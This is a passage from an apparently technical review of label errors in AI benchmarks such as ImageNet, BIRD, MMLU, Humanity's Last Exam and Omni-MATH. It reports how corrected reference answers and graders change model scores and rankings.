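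Relabelling also involves judgement. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2024) compared several earlier relabelling studies. More than one study had reviewed 57.2% of the photographs, but only 33% of the whole set had identical labels in every study that reviewed them. Many classes have unclear boundaries. For example, "laptop" and "notebook" are separate classes, and every image labelled "canoe" in the validation set shows a kayak.

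Volkov and colleagues therefore revised the class definitions as they relabelled all 50,000 photographs from scratch. According to their 2026 version, ReImageNet, about 12% of the original labels are wrong. A third of the photographs have more than one right label, and 3.8% show nothing from the 1,000 classes. The table gives their scores for ten models, with ranks in brackets. The last column covers the 2,763 photographs whose single right label differs from the original.

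| Model | Original labels | New labels | Mislabelled photographs, new labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-02 | 91.3% (1) | 91.4% (1) | 35.6% (10) |
| EfficientNet-L2 | 89.8% (2) | 90.5% (2) | 36.3% (8) |
| EfficientNetV2 | 87.1% (3) | 88.2% (5) | 36.7% (7) |
| SigLIP2-g | 86.7% (4) | 89.0% (3) | 42.6% (6) |
| DINOv3 | 86.5% (5) | 87.7% (7) | 35.9% (9) |
| SigLIP2 | 85.8% (6) | 88.4% (4) | 43.0% (5) |
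| SigLIP | 84.9% (7) | 87.9% (6) | 43.7% (4) |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.5% (8) | 77.6% (8) | 46.1% (1) |
| Qwen3-VL | 71.0% (9) | 77.0% (9) | 45.7% (3) |
| Gemma 4 | 69.5% (10) | 74.9% (10) | 45.9% (2) |

The top two and bottom three keep their places, and the five models between them change order. Spearman's coefficient between the first two rankings, calculated from the table, is 0.92. Some of these changes may come from accepting several answers per photograph rather than from correcting wrong labels. On the mislabelled photographs alone, the order nearly reverses, with a coefficient of −0.89 against the original ranking.

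So the pattern from 2021 still appears without ResNet-50's flags, but model size explains it poorly. The same team had earlier relabelled 625 classes for *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026). In that study, InternVL3.5, with 38 billion parameters, ranked 11th of 13 models overall but first on the mislabelled photographs. Training seems to matter more. EVA-02 and the EfficientNets learned from ImageNet's training labels, which were produced in a similar way to the benchmark's labels and probably contain similar mistakes, while the language models depend much less on those training labels.

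These newer labels may also be biased. The annotators could see suggestions from OpenCLIP, which, like SigLIP, learned from images paired with text. In a later check, they saw suggestions from multimodal language models. These suggestions may have raised the scores of similar models on difficult photographs.

### Benchmarks made from failures

Some benchmarks contain a far higher share of label errors than ImageNet because their makers keep only the items that models get wrong. Guo (2026) measured this effect in *Hard or Mislabeled?* using the ReImageNet labels. By Guo's count, 11.1% of all ImageNet photographs are mislabelled, compared with 28% of those that one ResNet-50 misclassifies and 61% of those that 66 networks all misclassify.

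ImageNet-Hard is a benchmark of this kind, and about half of it comes from ImageNet. For 32% of those photographs, none of the accepted answers is right. Guo found that these errors changed the ranking of models little, although an error rate this high could in principle reorder them completely. Kendall's τ, another rank correlation that is 1 for identical rankings, was 0.93 between the original and corrected rankings, and models in the top ten moved by at most two places.

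Scores depended heavily on the scoring rule. Adding the new labels to the accepted answers raised the best model's accuracy by 8.0 points. Accepting only the new labels, and leaving out photographs that show no ImageNet class, raised it by 1.0 point. The first rule still accepts wrong original labels, so it overstates the importance of the correction.

The choice of relabelling also matters, because ReaL and ReImageNet agree on only 86% of photographs about whether the original label is right. According to ReaL, 15.7% of the original labels are wrong.

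### Names in news stories

Rankings on text benchmarks are similarly stable. In CoNLL-2003, a collection of news stories, systems mark the names of people, organisations, places and other things. Stanislawek and colleagues (2019), in *Named Entity Recognition*, corrected the test labels they were sure were wrong and scored five systems again. All five gained between 0.6 and 1.0 points, and their overall order stayed the same. The top two systems swapped only on place names, where Flair had led ELMo by 94.01 to 93.87 but trailed by 94.72 to 94.92 after the correction.

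The later corrections of this dataset disagree much as the log templates do. *CoNLL#* (Rueda, Álvarez Mellado and Lignos, 2024) compared several of them word by word. CoNLL++ changes 309 of the original labels and CoNLL-CODAIT changes 565, yet the two differ from each other on 544. One reason is that CoNLL-CODAIT changed the rules. For example, it labels "Japan" as an organisation when the word means the national football team, which is a place under the original guidelines.

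Correcting labels may help more with analysing systems' mistakes than with ranking the systems. *CleanCoNLL* (Rücker and Akbik, 2023) changed 7.0% of the labels in the collection. Judged by its labels, 47% of the apparent errors of leading systems had been correct predictions, and this share fell to 6% after the correction.

### Language models as error detectors

Researchers can now have language models flag doubtful labels without training a classifier for each dataset. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) combined four models and several prompts to check whether short texts were consistent with their sources. Two of the researchers then reviewed every example where the combined answer differed from the label. In samples of 160 from each of four datasets, between 6% and 21% of the labels were wrong. When the models were more than 95% confident, over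 two-thirds of the labels they disputed were errors. Like confident learning, this method misses mistakes that the models share with the annotators, because the researchers accepted every label the models agreed with.

Some errors are missing labels. In object detection, a system must draw a box around each object and name it, and annotators often overlook objects. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, relabelled four such datasets, with at least 11 people judging each object. In COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, they found 16,219 unlabelled objects but only 254 with the wrong class. The new labels changed the models' scores but left their ranking largely the same.

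Penquitt and colleagues also used these real errors to test current detection algorithms, which had done well on artificial errors. The algorithms missed many of the real ones and raised many false alarms.

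## Correcting database questions and running the systems again

Text-to-SQL benchmarks often have faults in the questions themselves, so researchers who correct them need to re-run the systems instead of re-scoring old outputs.

SQL is the standard language for querying databases. A text-to-SQL system receives a question in English and a description of a database's tables, and writes a query that should return the answer. The benchmark runs this query and a reference query on the same database and compares the results. A system's execution accuracy is the share of questions for which the two results match.

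Jin and Zhu audited two such benchmarks, BIRD and Spider 2.0-Snow. BIRD has a hidden test set and a public development set of 1,534 questions, many with a hint that explains a term or column. Its makers later picked 500 of these questions for a smaller set called Mini-Dev. Spider 2.0-Snow has 547 questions with much longer queries, but only 121 of its reference queries are public.

### Four kinds of error

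Jin and Zhu sort the errors by what the reference query conflicts with. Some questions have more than one kind of error, so the counts for each kind add up to more than the totals.

| Kind of error | Example | BIRD Mini-Dev | Spider 2.0-Snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query conflicts with the question | Longitude and latitude swapped | 77 | 37 |
| Query conflicts with the database | Everyone who edited a post treated as its owner | 152 | 44 |
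| Query or hint conflicts with domain knowledge | "K-12" read as grades 1 to 12 | 28 | 9 |
| Question is ambiguous | "Doctor's diagnosis" could come from either of two tables | 78 | 18 |
| Questions with any error | | 263 of 498 (52.8%) | 76 of 121 (62.8%) |

The first example comes from a question about the weather within 5 km of latitude 26.75 and longitude 51.5. The database function takes the longitude first, but the reference query gives the latitude first, so it searches north-western Ukraine instead of the Persian Gulf.

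The "K-12" question asks which state special schools have the most pupils in grades 1 to 12. The hint defines grades 1 to 12 as K-12, so the reference query uses K-12 enrolment, which includes kindergarten. A system gets the point for following the hint but may lose it for leaving out kindergarten.

### How the audit worked

The audit began with SAR-Agent, a program built on OpenAI's o3 model that runs test queries on the database and then writes a report on each reference query. One BIRD question asks what percentage of game cards without a power value are in French, and the reference query returns 13.0%. SAR-Agent counted 31,053 such cards, then found that joining them to the translations table produced 128,569 rows, because a card appears once for every language. The reference query had counted rows instead of cards. Of the 31,053 cards, 14,892 have a French translation, so the right answer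 is 48.0%.

Two of the researchers then independently judged every question that SAR-Agent had flagged, and all four discussed the disagreements. Finally, they searched the other questions on the same databases for mistakes like those they had confirmed. For BIRD, they also added the errors found in an earlier audit by experts at the company Arcwise.

| | BIRD Mini-Dev | Spider 2.0-Snow |
|---|---|---|
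| Flagged by SAR-Agent | 274 | 79 |
| Confirmed by the researchers | 228 (83%) | 70 (89%) |
| Added afterward | 35 | 6 |

SAR-Agent had found 138 (85.7%) of Arcwise's 161 errors. The 23 it missed account for most of the 35 additions to BIRD, so the manual search seems to have contributed only 12. The true number of errors may be higher, because the researchers did not check every unflagged question.

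However, the researchers saw SAR-Agent's argument when they judged each case, which may have made them more inclined to agree with it. At least one of their objections was too broad. In the first version of the paper, Jin and Zhu faulted five queries for leaving out Formula 1 drivers who finished one or more laps behind the leader. In the published version, they narrowed the objection to drivers who had covered at least 90% of the winner's distance.

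In *SALUS*, Zhou, Colaco and colleagues (2026) independently tested SAR-Agent on 298 BIRD questions that they had checked by hand. It flagged 138 of the 166 wrong references and 25 of the 132 correct ones, a precision of 85%, which is close to Jin and Zhu's figure. But more than half of these questions had errors. If only a third did, the same rates would give a precision of about 69%, so people still need to review what the program flags.

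### Why audits disagree about the error rate

Estimates of the error rate in BIRD's development questions vary widely. Arcwise found errors in 161 Mini-Dev questions, or 32.3% of the set. Zhou and colleagues found errors in 34% of a random sample of 200 questions, and they cite two other audits of the development set that found errors in 6.9% and 50.1% of questions. Jin and Zhu corrected 48 of 100 questions.

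Chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference between 34% and 48%. A stricter standard for ambiguity probably accounts for part of it. Jin and Zhu call 30% of their faulty Mini-Dev questions ambiguous, while Zhou and colleagues put only 14 of their 166 errors (8%) in that category. Zhou and colleagues' two annotators followed the same instructions but agreed on only 86% of the questions, and their supervisors settled the rest.

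### The same 16 systems on 100 questions

To measure the effect on rankings, Jin and Zhu drew 100 development questions at random and corrected the 48 that had errors. They changed 41 reference queries, 19 questions, 17 hints and one table description. They then ran all 16 systems from BIRD's leaderboard that had public code and that they could get working on their machines.

For six questions, they also inserted rows into the database so that certain wrong queries would no longer return the right result. These rows barely changed the ranking, as the corrected rankings with and without them have a correlation of 0.95. Still, accepting wrong queries can be a serious weakness of execution accuracy. A later paper by the same four researchers, *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering* (Zhu and Choi, 2026), found that the check had an average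 false positive rate of 32.8% during training.

The table gives each system's score out of 100, with its rank in brackets. The last column gives the scores after people repaired the reference queries but left the questions and hints unchanged.

| System | Original | Fully corrected | Only queries corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contextual-SQL | 73 (1) | 71 (7) | 69 (13) |
| OpenSearch-SQL | 71 (2) | 69 (11) | 71 (7) |
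| CSC-SQL | 67 (3) | 74 (6) | 70 (10) |
| GSR | 66 (4) | 68 (13) | 75 (3) |
| Alpha-SQL | 65 (5) | 78 (3) | 76 (2) |
| GenaSQL | 64 (6) | 81 (1) | 75 (3) |
| CHESS | 62 (7) | 81 (1) | 80 (1) |
| E-SQL | 62 (7) | 70 (8) | 75 (3) |
| OmniSQL | 60 (9) | 69 (11) | 71 (7) |
| RSL-SQL | 60 (9) | 76 (4) | 71 (7) |
| DTS-SQL | 60 (9) | 56 (15) | 58 (15) |
| TA-SQL | 59 (12) | 70 (8) | 74 (6) |
| DIN-SQL | 59 (12) | 70 (8) | 70 (10) |
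| MAC-SQL | 58 (14) | 75 (5) | 70 (10) |
| DAIL-SQL | 56 (15) | 68 (13) | 63 (14) |
| SFT CodeS-15B | 56 (15) | 52 (16) | 58 (15) |

After full correction, 12 systems scored higher and four scored lower. Relative changes in score ranged from −7% for SFT CodeS-15B to 31% for CHESS, which rose from 7th place to a tie for 1st. MAC-SQL climbed nine places, and GSR and OpenSearch-SQL each fell nine.

### Which changes exceed chance

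With 100 questions, a score of 62% has a standard error of 4.9 points. On the original questions, the 11 systems from GSR in 4th place to MAC-SQL in 14th were within 8 points of each other, so much of their order could be due to chance. GSR's fall of nine places is weak evidence for the same reason. Its score rose by 2 points, and another 2 points would have tied it for 8th.

Some of the score changes are statistically significant. After the corrections, CHESS was newly marked right on 26 questions and, judging by its total, newly marked wrong on 7. McNemar's paired test gives 19/√33 = 3.3, well above the significance threshold of 1.96. A typical system's mark changed on about 24 questions, so its score had to shift by roughly 10 points to be significant. Eight of the 16 systems rose by 11 points or more. The largest of the four declines was 4 points, well short of significance.

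The reversal between CHESS and Contextual-SQL also looks real. Contextual-SQL led by 11 points before the correction and trailed by 10 after it, a shift of 21 points. If the changes in the two systems' marks were unrelated, the standard error of that shift would be about 7 points, so the shift would be about three standard errors. This overstates the evidence a little, because the pair was picked out after the results were known. CHESS still isn't clearly the best system on the corrected scores, since it ties with GenaSQL and leads Alpha-SQL by only 3 points.

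Jin and Zhu report a rank correlation of 0.85 between the ranking on the 100 original questions and the leaderboard ranking on the full development set. The correlation between the rankings on the original and corrected questions is only 0.32.

The first figure serves as a baseline. It measures how much the order changes when a small sample replaces the full set and someone else runs the systems, some with a different language model. The correction changed the order much more, but with only 16 systems, the 95% confidence interval around 0.32 runs from about −0.2 to 0.7. A second run on the unchanged questions would have shown how much of the reordering comes from re-running the systems alone.

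### New reference queries and reworded questions

Jin and Zhu list the questions on which CHESS and SFT CodeS-15B gained or lost a point, so we can separate the causes of these changes. The last row below is derived from the total scores.

| What the researchers changed | CHESS | SFT CodeS-15B |
|---|---|---|
| Only the reference query | +12, −1 | +6, −3 |
| The query and the question or hint | +14, −2 | +3, −10 |
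| Only the question or hint | −1 | 0 |
| None of these | −3 | 0 |
| Change in score | +19 | −4 |

In the first row, 11 of CHESS's 12 original queries already matched the corrected reference, so it had lost those points unfairly. In 5 of the 12 cases, the annotators had forgotten to exclude duplicates from a count. SFT CodeS-15B made the same mistake as the annotators on two questions and lost both points after the correction. The three losses in the fourth row could come from the inserted database rows or from chance differences between runs.

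The second row combines the effects of new wording and new reference queries, but the version with only the queries corrected helps to separate them. CHESS scores 80 on that version, so 18 of the 19 points it gained don't depend on rewording. GSR, however, ranks 3rd on that version and falls to 13th only when the questions and hints change too. Contextual-SQL drops 12 places when only the queries are corrected, more than any system moved after full correction.

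The published scores also give a correlation of 0.39 between the original ranking and the ranking with only the reference queries corrected, so correcting the queries alone changes the order almost as much as the full correction does. The correlation between the two corrected rankings is 0.59. Zhu and Choi argue that these rankings measure different abilities, because the full correction tests systems on clean questions, while the query-only correction keeps the flawed questions that real users might ask.

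### Systems that learned the annotators' habits

A system trained on BIRD's examples may learn the annotators' mistakes. Zhu and Choi checked about 2,500 of the training examples and corrected 61% of them. A model they trained on the examples after correction scored 11% to 16% higher on corrected Mini-Dev questions than one trained on the original versions.

The 16 systems fit this pattern. With the full correction, the four that use models fine-tuned for the task gained an average of 2 points, and the other 12 gained an average of 10. Contextual-SQL, one of the 12, lost 2 points, but it uses a second model to choose among its candidate queries, and that model, judging by its name, was trained for BIRD.

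Another possible explanation is the use of SAR-Agent. The researchers revised each question up to three times to reach agreement with it, so the wording of the questions may have come to suit models similar to o3. The ten systems that ran on GPT-4o, also from OpenAI, gained 11 points on average, while the other six gained 3. None of the ten is fine-tuned, so these averages can't separate the two explanations. Alpha-SQL, which uses neither GPT-4o nor fine-tuning, gained 13 points, which slightly favours the fine-tuning explanation.

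An earlier study, *Understanding the Effects of Noise in Text-to-SQL* (2024), also found that correcting BIRD's reference queries helped simpler systems. After the corrections, language models with a plain prompt overtook the leading prompting methods.

### What the benchmarks' makers fixed

In September 2023, before any of these recent audits, the BIRD team checked every question in the development set and fixed all the errors it found, according to the project's website, *A Big Bench for Large-Scale Database Grounded Text-to-SQLs*. GPT-4's score rose from 46.35% to 49.15% and ChatGPT's from 37.22% to 42.24%, so GPT-4's lead shrank.

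BIRD (2025) revised Mini-Dev in July 2025, but Jin and Zhu's figure of 52.8% is for the first version. A new development set followed on 6 November 2025, two months before Jin and Zhu's paper appeared. Five PhD researchers led the review with help from engineers and master's students, and Arcwise made suggestions. The BIRD team considers some ambiguity a natural part of human questions and plans a version in which systems can ask for clarification.

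Zhou and colleagues checked the November update against their sample of 200 questions. Of the 68 errors they had found, 47 were unchanged. They estimate that about 37% of the updated set is still wrong, compared with 39% before. If the update had fixed the other 21 errors and introduced none, the error rate in the sample would have dropped to about 24%. Unless the 37% estimate is too high, the update must have changed some questions without correcting them or added new errors.

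The Spider team's first fix had a similarly small effect. In July 2025 the team reworded 71 of the 121 public questions to remove ambiguity. Jin and Zhu found that this lowered the error rate from 66.1% to 62.8% and introduced new errors in six questions. One reworded question is about the percentage of motorcyclists killed in collisions, but defines this as deaths divided by collisions, which could exceed 100%. The team updated its reference queries on 29 October 2025, after Jin and Zhu had collected their data, so the 62.8% may be out of date.

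### How large a lead needs to be

Zhou and colleagues calculate that, with 37% of the references wrong, any lead below 5.09 points on BIRD's development set is unreliable. By this standard, the top system can't be told apart from the next 20. Their calculation assumes that the errors don't favour either of the systems being compared. Jin and Zhu's results suggest that errors often do favour one system, since correction shifted the gap between CHESS and Contextual-SQL by 21 points. Leads well above 5 points may therefore be unreliable too, especially between a system trained on BIRD and one that was not.

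The hidden test set, which determines the official ranking, may have the same problem. Zhou and colleagues found that systems with nearly equal development scores keep their order on the test set more often than the researchers would expect if the test references had no errors. Similar errors in both sets could explain this.

Data engineers and database students scored 92.96% on BIRD's test set. If a third of that set's references gave wrong results, people who answered every question correctly would score only about 67%. Either the test set has far fewer errors than the development set, or the participants often interpreted questions as the annotators did. This also makes claims of human-level performance harder to judge. Zhu and Choi's best model scored 94.2% on the fully corrected Mini-Dev, but the human score comes from different questions with uncorrected references.

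### Other corrected versions of BIRD

Several teams have corrected BIRD by their own rules. Jin and Zhu extended Arcwise's corrections of Mini-Dev and released two versions. One has 132 new reference queries and some reworded questions and hints, and the other has 80 new queries and no other changes. *Benchmarking Text-to-Python against Text-to-SQL* (2026) automatically accepted 1,193 of the 1,534 development references because three language models agreed on them. Experts reviewed the rest. Like Nahum and colleagues' check of text labels, this automatic acceptance can miss mistakes that models and annotators share.

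*MCI-SQL* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a new text-to-SQL system and a corrected development set, BIRD-clear. Ten graduate students corrected 412 questions over 15 days. If a better query returned the same result as the original reference query, they kept the original, since only the result affects the score.

| | MCI-SQL | Arctic-Text2SQL-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| 412 questions, original | 44.7% | 42.0% |
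| 412 questions, corrected | 65.8% | 43.9% |
| Full set, original | 72.0% | 68.7% |
| Full set, corrected | 77.7% | 69.2% |

The correction increases MCI-SQL's lead from 3.3 to 8.5 points. As with LUNAR's rules for log templates, the developers' own system gains most, which may be because developers are more likely to notice errors that lower their own system's score. But Arctic-Text2SQL-R1 learned from BIRD's training examples, so it may also lose points for reproducing the annotators' mistakes. Running both systems on Jin and Zhu's versions of Mini-Dev would help to distinguish these explanations, because neither team worked on those corrections.

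New papers still don't all use the same corrected version. *Memo-SQL* (2026) reports its main results on the original development set because few published systems have scores on the November 2025 version. *NL2SQLBench* (2026) reports several errors that earlier audits had missed, including a reference query that returns a card's identifier instead of the name.

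## Exam questions with wrong or outdated answers

Finding a wrong answer in an exam benchmark usually takes someone who knows the subject, because exam answers can rarely be tested by running them, as reference queries in a text-to-SQL benchmark can. Several teams have had experts recheck the exams that developers use to compare language models, and most of the errors they found had been there from the start. Other answers were correct when written but are now outdated, which affects rankings in a different way.

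### Removing faulty questions from MMLU

MMLU is a multiple-choice exam with about 14,000 questions in 57 subjects. Students collected the questions from free online sources. For *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema, Leang and colleagues, 2024), 14 experts checked 100 random questions from each subject, 5,700 in total. They asked whether the question and its options were clear, whether exactly one option was right, and whether that option matched the reference answer. They traced questions to their sources where they could.

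More than 9% of the checked questions had an error. That sample gives every subject equal weight, and the estimate for the whole exam is lower, at 6.49%. Virology was the worst subject, with errors in 57 of 100 questions, including 33 with wrong reference answers. One of its reference answers for how to prevent Ebola outbreaks is to send the American army to West Africa. In one Formal Logic question, (F ∧ L) ∧ ¬C is marked right and F ∧ L ∧ ¬C is marked wrong, although the two formulas are equivalent.

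Gema and colleagues compared the scores of ten leading models of 2024 on all questions in a subject with their scores on only the fault-free questions. They did this for five subjects with many errors, and did not replace the old answers with the experts' answers. The top-ranked model changed in Logical Fallacies and College Chemistry, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet stayed first in Professional Law and Human Sexuality.

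In Virology, Llama 3.1 405B rises from 8th place to a four-way tie for 1st among the same ten models. Its reported rise from 16th to 1st, the largest reported change, combines ranks from two different lists. The 16th place is from HELM, a public leaderboard with dozens of models, and the 1st place is among the ten.

Even that change is weak evidence, because removing the faulty questions left only 43. Judging by the published scores, the four leaders each got 40 of these right, and GPT-4, in last place, got 37.

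GPT-4's published score in Human Sexuality drops from 0.91 to 0.43 when faulty questions are removed. If both scores come from the same set of questions, the removal could cause this drop only if at least 84% of the questions were faulty, far more than in Virology. A failure in collecting or grading the answers seems more likely.

Some models did as well on the faulty questions in Professional Law and Formal Logic as on the sound ones, or better. Gema and colleagues take this as possible evidence that the models had memorised the exam. For law, a simpler explanation is that some questions don't say which country's law applies, and a model that assumes US law can still pick the reference answer.

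The experts' verdicts are mostly reliable. Three annotators rechecked five subjects, and their agreement on whether a question had an error ranged from a Cohen's kappa of 0.64 in Human Sexuality to 1.0 in Formal Logic (0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, also checked 100 of the high-school mathematics questions and agreed with the experts on 99. In the remaining question, an expert had marked a correct reference answer as wrong.

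Language models of 2024 could not reliably identify faulty exam questions on their own. The best detector that Gema and colleagues tested, Claude 3 Opus with paragraphs from Wikipedia, found 83% of the faulty questions, but most of the questions it flagged were fine.

### Repairing Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions that experts wrote to be hard for leading models, so a wrong answer is harder to spot than in MMLU. Alibaba, the Chinese company that develops the Qwen models, checked the exam in *HLE-Verified*. Outside specialists, mostly researchers with master's degrees or doctorates, judged each question, its answer and the accompanying explanation. Language models also made eight attempts at each question, and Alibaba's own reviewers then made the final decision.

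The reviewers accepted 668 questions unchanged. They revised another 1,143 after two outside teams independently proposed repairs. They classed the remaining 689 as uncertain, because a verdict would have required unstated assumptions, outside references or expertise they did not have. They repaired questions only in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, so many questions in other subjects are uncertain because there was no reliable way to check them, not because anyone found a mistake.

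Some of the 1,143 revisions (46% of the exam) changed only the explanation, which doesn't affect the score. In the published results, most models' gain on the whole exam is about 26% of their gain on the questions whose wording or answer changed. The other questions should add nothing to the gain, so roughly a quarter of the exam probably had a change that could affect scores.

The team re-ran the models because many questions had new wording, and averaged five attempts per question. The table shows accuracy in percent on the text-only questions, with ranks in brackets. The last two columns cover only questions with new wording or a new answer.

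| Model | All, original | All, corrected | Revised, original | Revised, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4 (1) | 48.2 (1) | 19.0 (2) | 48.9 (3) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0 (2) | 46.8 (2) | 20.0 (1) | 50.2 (2) |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4 (3) | 43.3 (3) | 14.4 (3) | 52.5 (1) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0 (4) | 38.8 (4) | 14.2 (4) | 48.2 (5) |
| Qwen3-Max | 30.0 (4) | 38.2 (5) | 14.2 (4) | 48.5 (4) |
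| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9 (6) | 36.4 (6) | 7.9 (7) | 47.5 (6) |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 19.9 (7) | 29.0 (7) | 8.3 (6) | 43.1 (7) |

All seven models gain 8 to 12 points on the whole exam, and their order stays the same except for one broken tie, between Claude Opus 4.5 and Qwen3-Max. The tie may be a misprint, because the gains given in the paper's text imply original scores of about 30.1 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 29.3 for Qwen3-Max.

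GPT-5.2 moves from third place to first on the revised questions. It trailed Gemini 3 Pro by 4.6 points on the original versions and leads it by 3.6 on the corrected ones, a shift that is probably too large to be due to chance. Its lead over Claude Opus 4.6 is only 2.3 points. With at most about 650 questions, the standard error of a score near 50% can be as large as 2 points, so the order of GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 is uncertain.

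Alibaba's own model gains about as much as the others, unlike LUNAR and MCI-SQL, which gained the most from their own developers' corrections. But the repairs may favor language models in general. Grok 4.1 Fast gets 43% of the revised questions right and, by subtraction, about 24% of the others. Language models proposed some of the repairs, and if a model's answer influenced the new reference answer, similar models will match it more often. The unrevised questions also include the uncertain group, where wrong reference answers may still lower scores.

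Some corrections are also debatable. In speculative decoding, one model drafts text and another accepts or rejects each piece. One exam question is about what share of the draft is accepted when both are the same model. The original answer was "less than 1", because calculations on real chips differ slightly from one run to another. The corrected answer is exactly 1, which is right in theory. An engineer could defend the original answer, so the question may be at fault rather than the answer.

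### Errors in answer keys and graders

Some exams use a program to calculate the reference answers, so one mistake in the program can make many answers wrong. In RuleArena Tax, a model has to work out how much tax a person owes from the tax rules and the person's details. In one case, the correct step on the form was to subtract 8,192 from 7,102 and enter zero if the result was negative. The program entered −1,090 instead, so its final answer was a refund of $387 when the person actually owed $703.

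In *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*, Xiao and Cai (2026) restored a missing rule, which changed 27 of the 300 reference answers. Re-scoring the models' existing responses with the corrected answers narrowed the gap between two of the models.

A bug in the grading code had a far larger effect in another tax benchmark, part of a collection called LegalBench. The code deleted the decimal point before reading a number, so it read $259,487.13 as 25,948,713. When Xiao and Cai corrected the code, without changing any reference answers, the share of accepted answers rose by more than 80 percentage points for each of three models.

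The mathematics exam Omni-MATH has 4,428 olympiad-level problems and uses a language model to grade answers. Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026) audited all the problems in *Benchmarks Saturate When The Model Gets Smarter Than The Judge*. One mathematician with doctoral-level training read every problem twice and edited 647 (14.6%), mostly to fix formatting or add missing information. The mathematician also tagged 247 problems (5.6%) that don't suit exact-answer grading, such as requests for a proof or an estimate.

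The audit did not change the reference answers, so these figures do not measure the share of wrong answers. It also did not measure how the edits affected the ranking. Instead, Ballon and colleagues used two graders to score five models on the 4,181 untagged problems. Omni-Judge is a small model that the benchmark's makers trained for grading, and GPT-5 mini is a newer general-purpose model.

| Model | Graded by Omni-Judge | Graded by GPT-5 mini |
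|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 87.0% (1) | 86.9% (2) |
| GPT-5 | 83.5% (2) | 84.5% (3) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83.4% (3) | 89.9% (1) |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 77.5% (4) | 83.0% (4) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 74.9% (5) | 79.3% (5) |

Gemini 3 Pro moves from third place to first when only the grader changes. To find out which grader was right, two mathematicians examined 100 of the 338 GPT-5 answers on which the graders disagreed. After excluding faulty problems, they found that Omni-Judge was wrong in 96.4% of these cases. It often treated equal expressions as different, such as 1/2 + √93/6 and (3 + √93)/6.

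This makes GPT-5 mini's ranking more credible, although the mathematicians did not check any of Gemini's answers. GPT-5 mini might favour GPT-5, since both come from OpenAI, but it ranks GPT-5 one place lower than Omni-Judge does.

*Omni-MATH* (2024), the benchmark's original paper, reported that Omni-Judge ranked the models of the time in the same order as GPT-4o did, so it looked adequate then. The two graders in the later audit disagreed most on the hardest quarter of the problems, so a grader may need replacing as models start to solve harder problems.

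A better grader doesn't correct errors in the answer key. The mathematicians found wrong or incomplete reference answers in 11 of the 100 cases. One problem asks for all pairs of positive integers (m, n) for which mn − 1 divides m² + n². The reference lists (2, 1), (3, 1), (1, 2) and (1, 3), but (9, 2) also works, because 17 divides 85. GPT-5 gave a general rule that covers every such pair. GPT-5 mini marked this answer wrong because it was instructed to treat the reference answer as correct.

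### Why a few errors matter near the top

In early 2025, leading models scored about 95% on GSM8K, a set of school-level arithmetic word problems, and some developers had stopped reporting it. Vendrow and colleagues checked how many of the remaining mistakes were the models' own rather than faults in the benchmark. They took 300 problems and inspected every one that at least one of several models had got wrong. They removed 26 and corrected the answer to one more. One removed problem begins with ten cow stalls and later refers to twenty.

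The 24 models tested made 10.1 mistakes on average before this cleaning and 5.2 after it, so the 27 faulty problems accounted for about five mistakes per model. On most of the faulty problems, the models still gave the reference answer, either because the intended meaning was clear enough or because the problem was in their training data.

Five marks is a lot among the top models. On the 274 cleaned problems, 13 of the 24 models made between one and four mistakes, and DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini tied for first with one each. These 13 models differ by at most three marks on the cleaned problems, so a four-mark difference between two of them on the faulty problems can outweigh any real difference. The published averages don't show which models changed places.

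Cleaning a benchmark also lets researchers see whether a model is reliable. On SVAMP, an easier arithmetic set, faulty questions accounted for 77% of the models' apparent mistakes. Some of the remaining mistakes followed a pattern. For example, an earlier version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes divided correctly, got a whole number and rounded it up anyway.

MMLU has now reached the same stage. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that several leading models score above 90% and developers reported no MMLU score for GPT-5.6 or Claude Opus 5. With 6.49% of the questions faulty, the 2e bound is 13 points, more than the 10 points between 90% and 100%. The true effect is probably smaller, because an unclear question can still have a correct reference answer.

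*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) calls a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are statistically alike and close to the highest score that seems attainable. Label errors lower the highest attainable score, so a benchmark can stop distinguishing between top models well before any of them reaches 100%.

### Answers that expire

An outdated answer was right when the benchmark appeared, so even a perfect check at that time would have passed it. One example is the answer to SelfAware's question about the most populous country. If one model's training data ends in 2021 and another's in 2025, and each gives the answer that was correct when its data ended, the second model's answer would be scored as wrong.

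| | Model's answer | Mark, reference "China" | Mark, reference "India" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data to 2021 | China | 1 | 0 |
| Data to 2025 | India | 0 | 1 |

Updating the reference answer changes the gap between the models by two marks. A model that looks up the answer on the web also loses the mark under the old reference answer, unless it finds a page that still gives the old answer.

Outdated answers are more likely than random errors to reverse a ranking, because they nearly always favour the older model, which learned the facts that were current when the answers were written. The bias grows as more facts change, so a series of new models can appear to be getting worse on an unchanged benchmark.

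Outdated reference answers can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose an exam has 1,000 questions, 50 of which have outdated reference answers. On the other 950, the older model gets 760 right and the newer one 779. On the 50 outdated questions, the older model gives the outdated answer 40 times and never the current one. The newer model gives the outdated answer 5 times and the current one 35 times. Graded with the outdated answers, the older model scores 80.0% and the newer one 78.4%. Correcting those 50 answers changes the scores to 76.0% and 81.4%.

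The audits of wrong answers provide little evidence of how common outdated answers are. Gema and colleagues don't use separate categories for outdated answers and answers that were never right. They do mention machine-learning questions based on past knowledge that may no longer apply, and law and accounting questions that could become outdated if US standards change.

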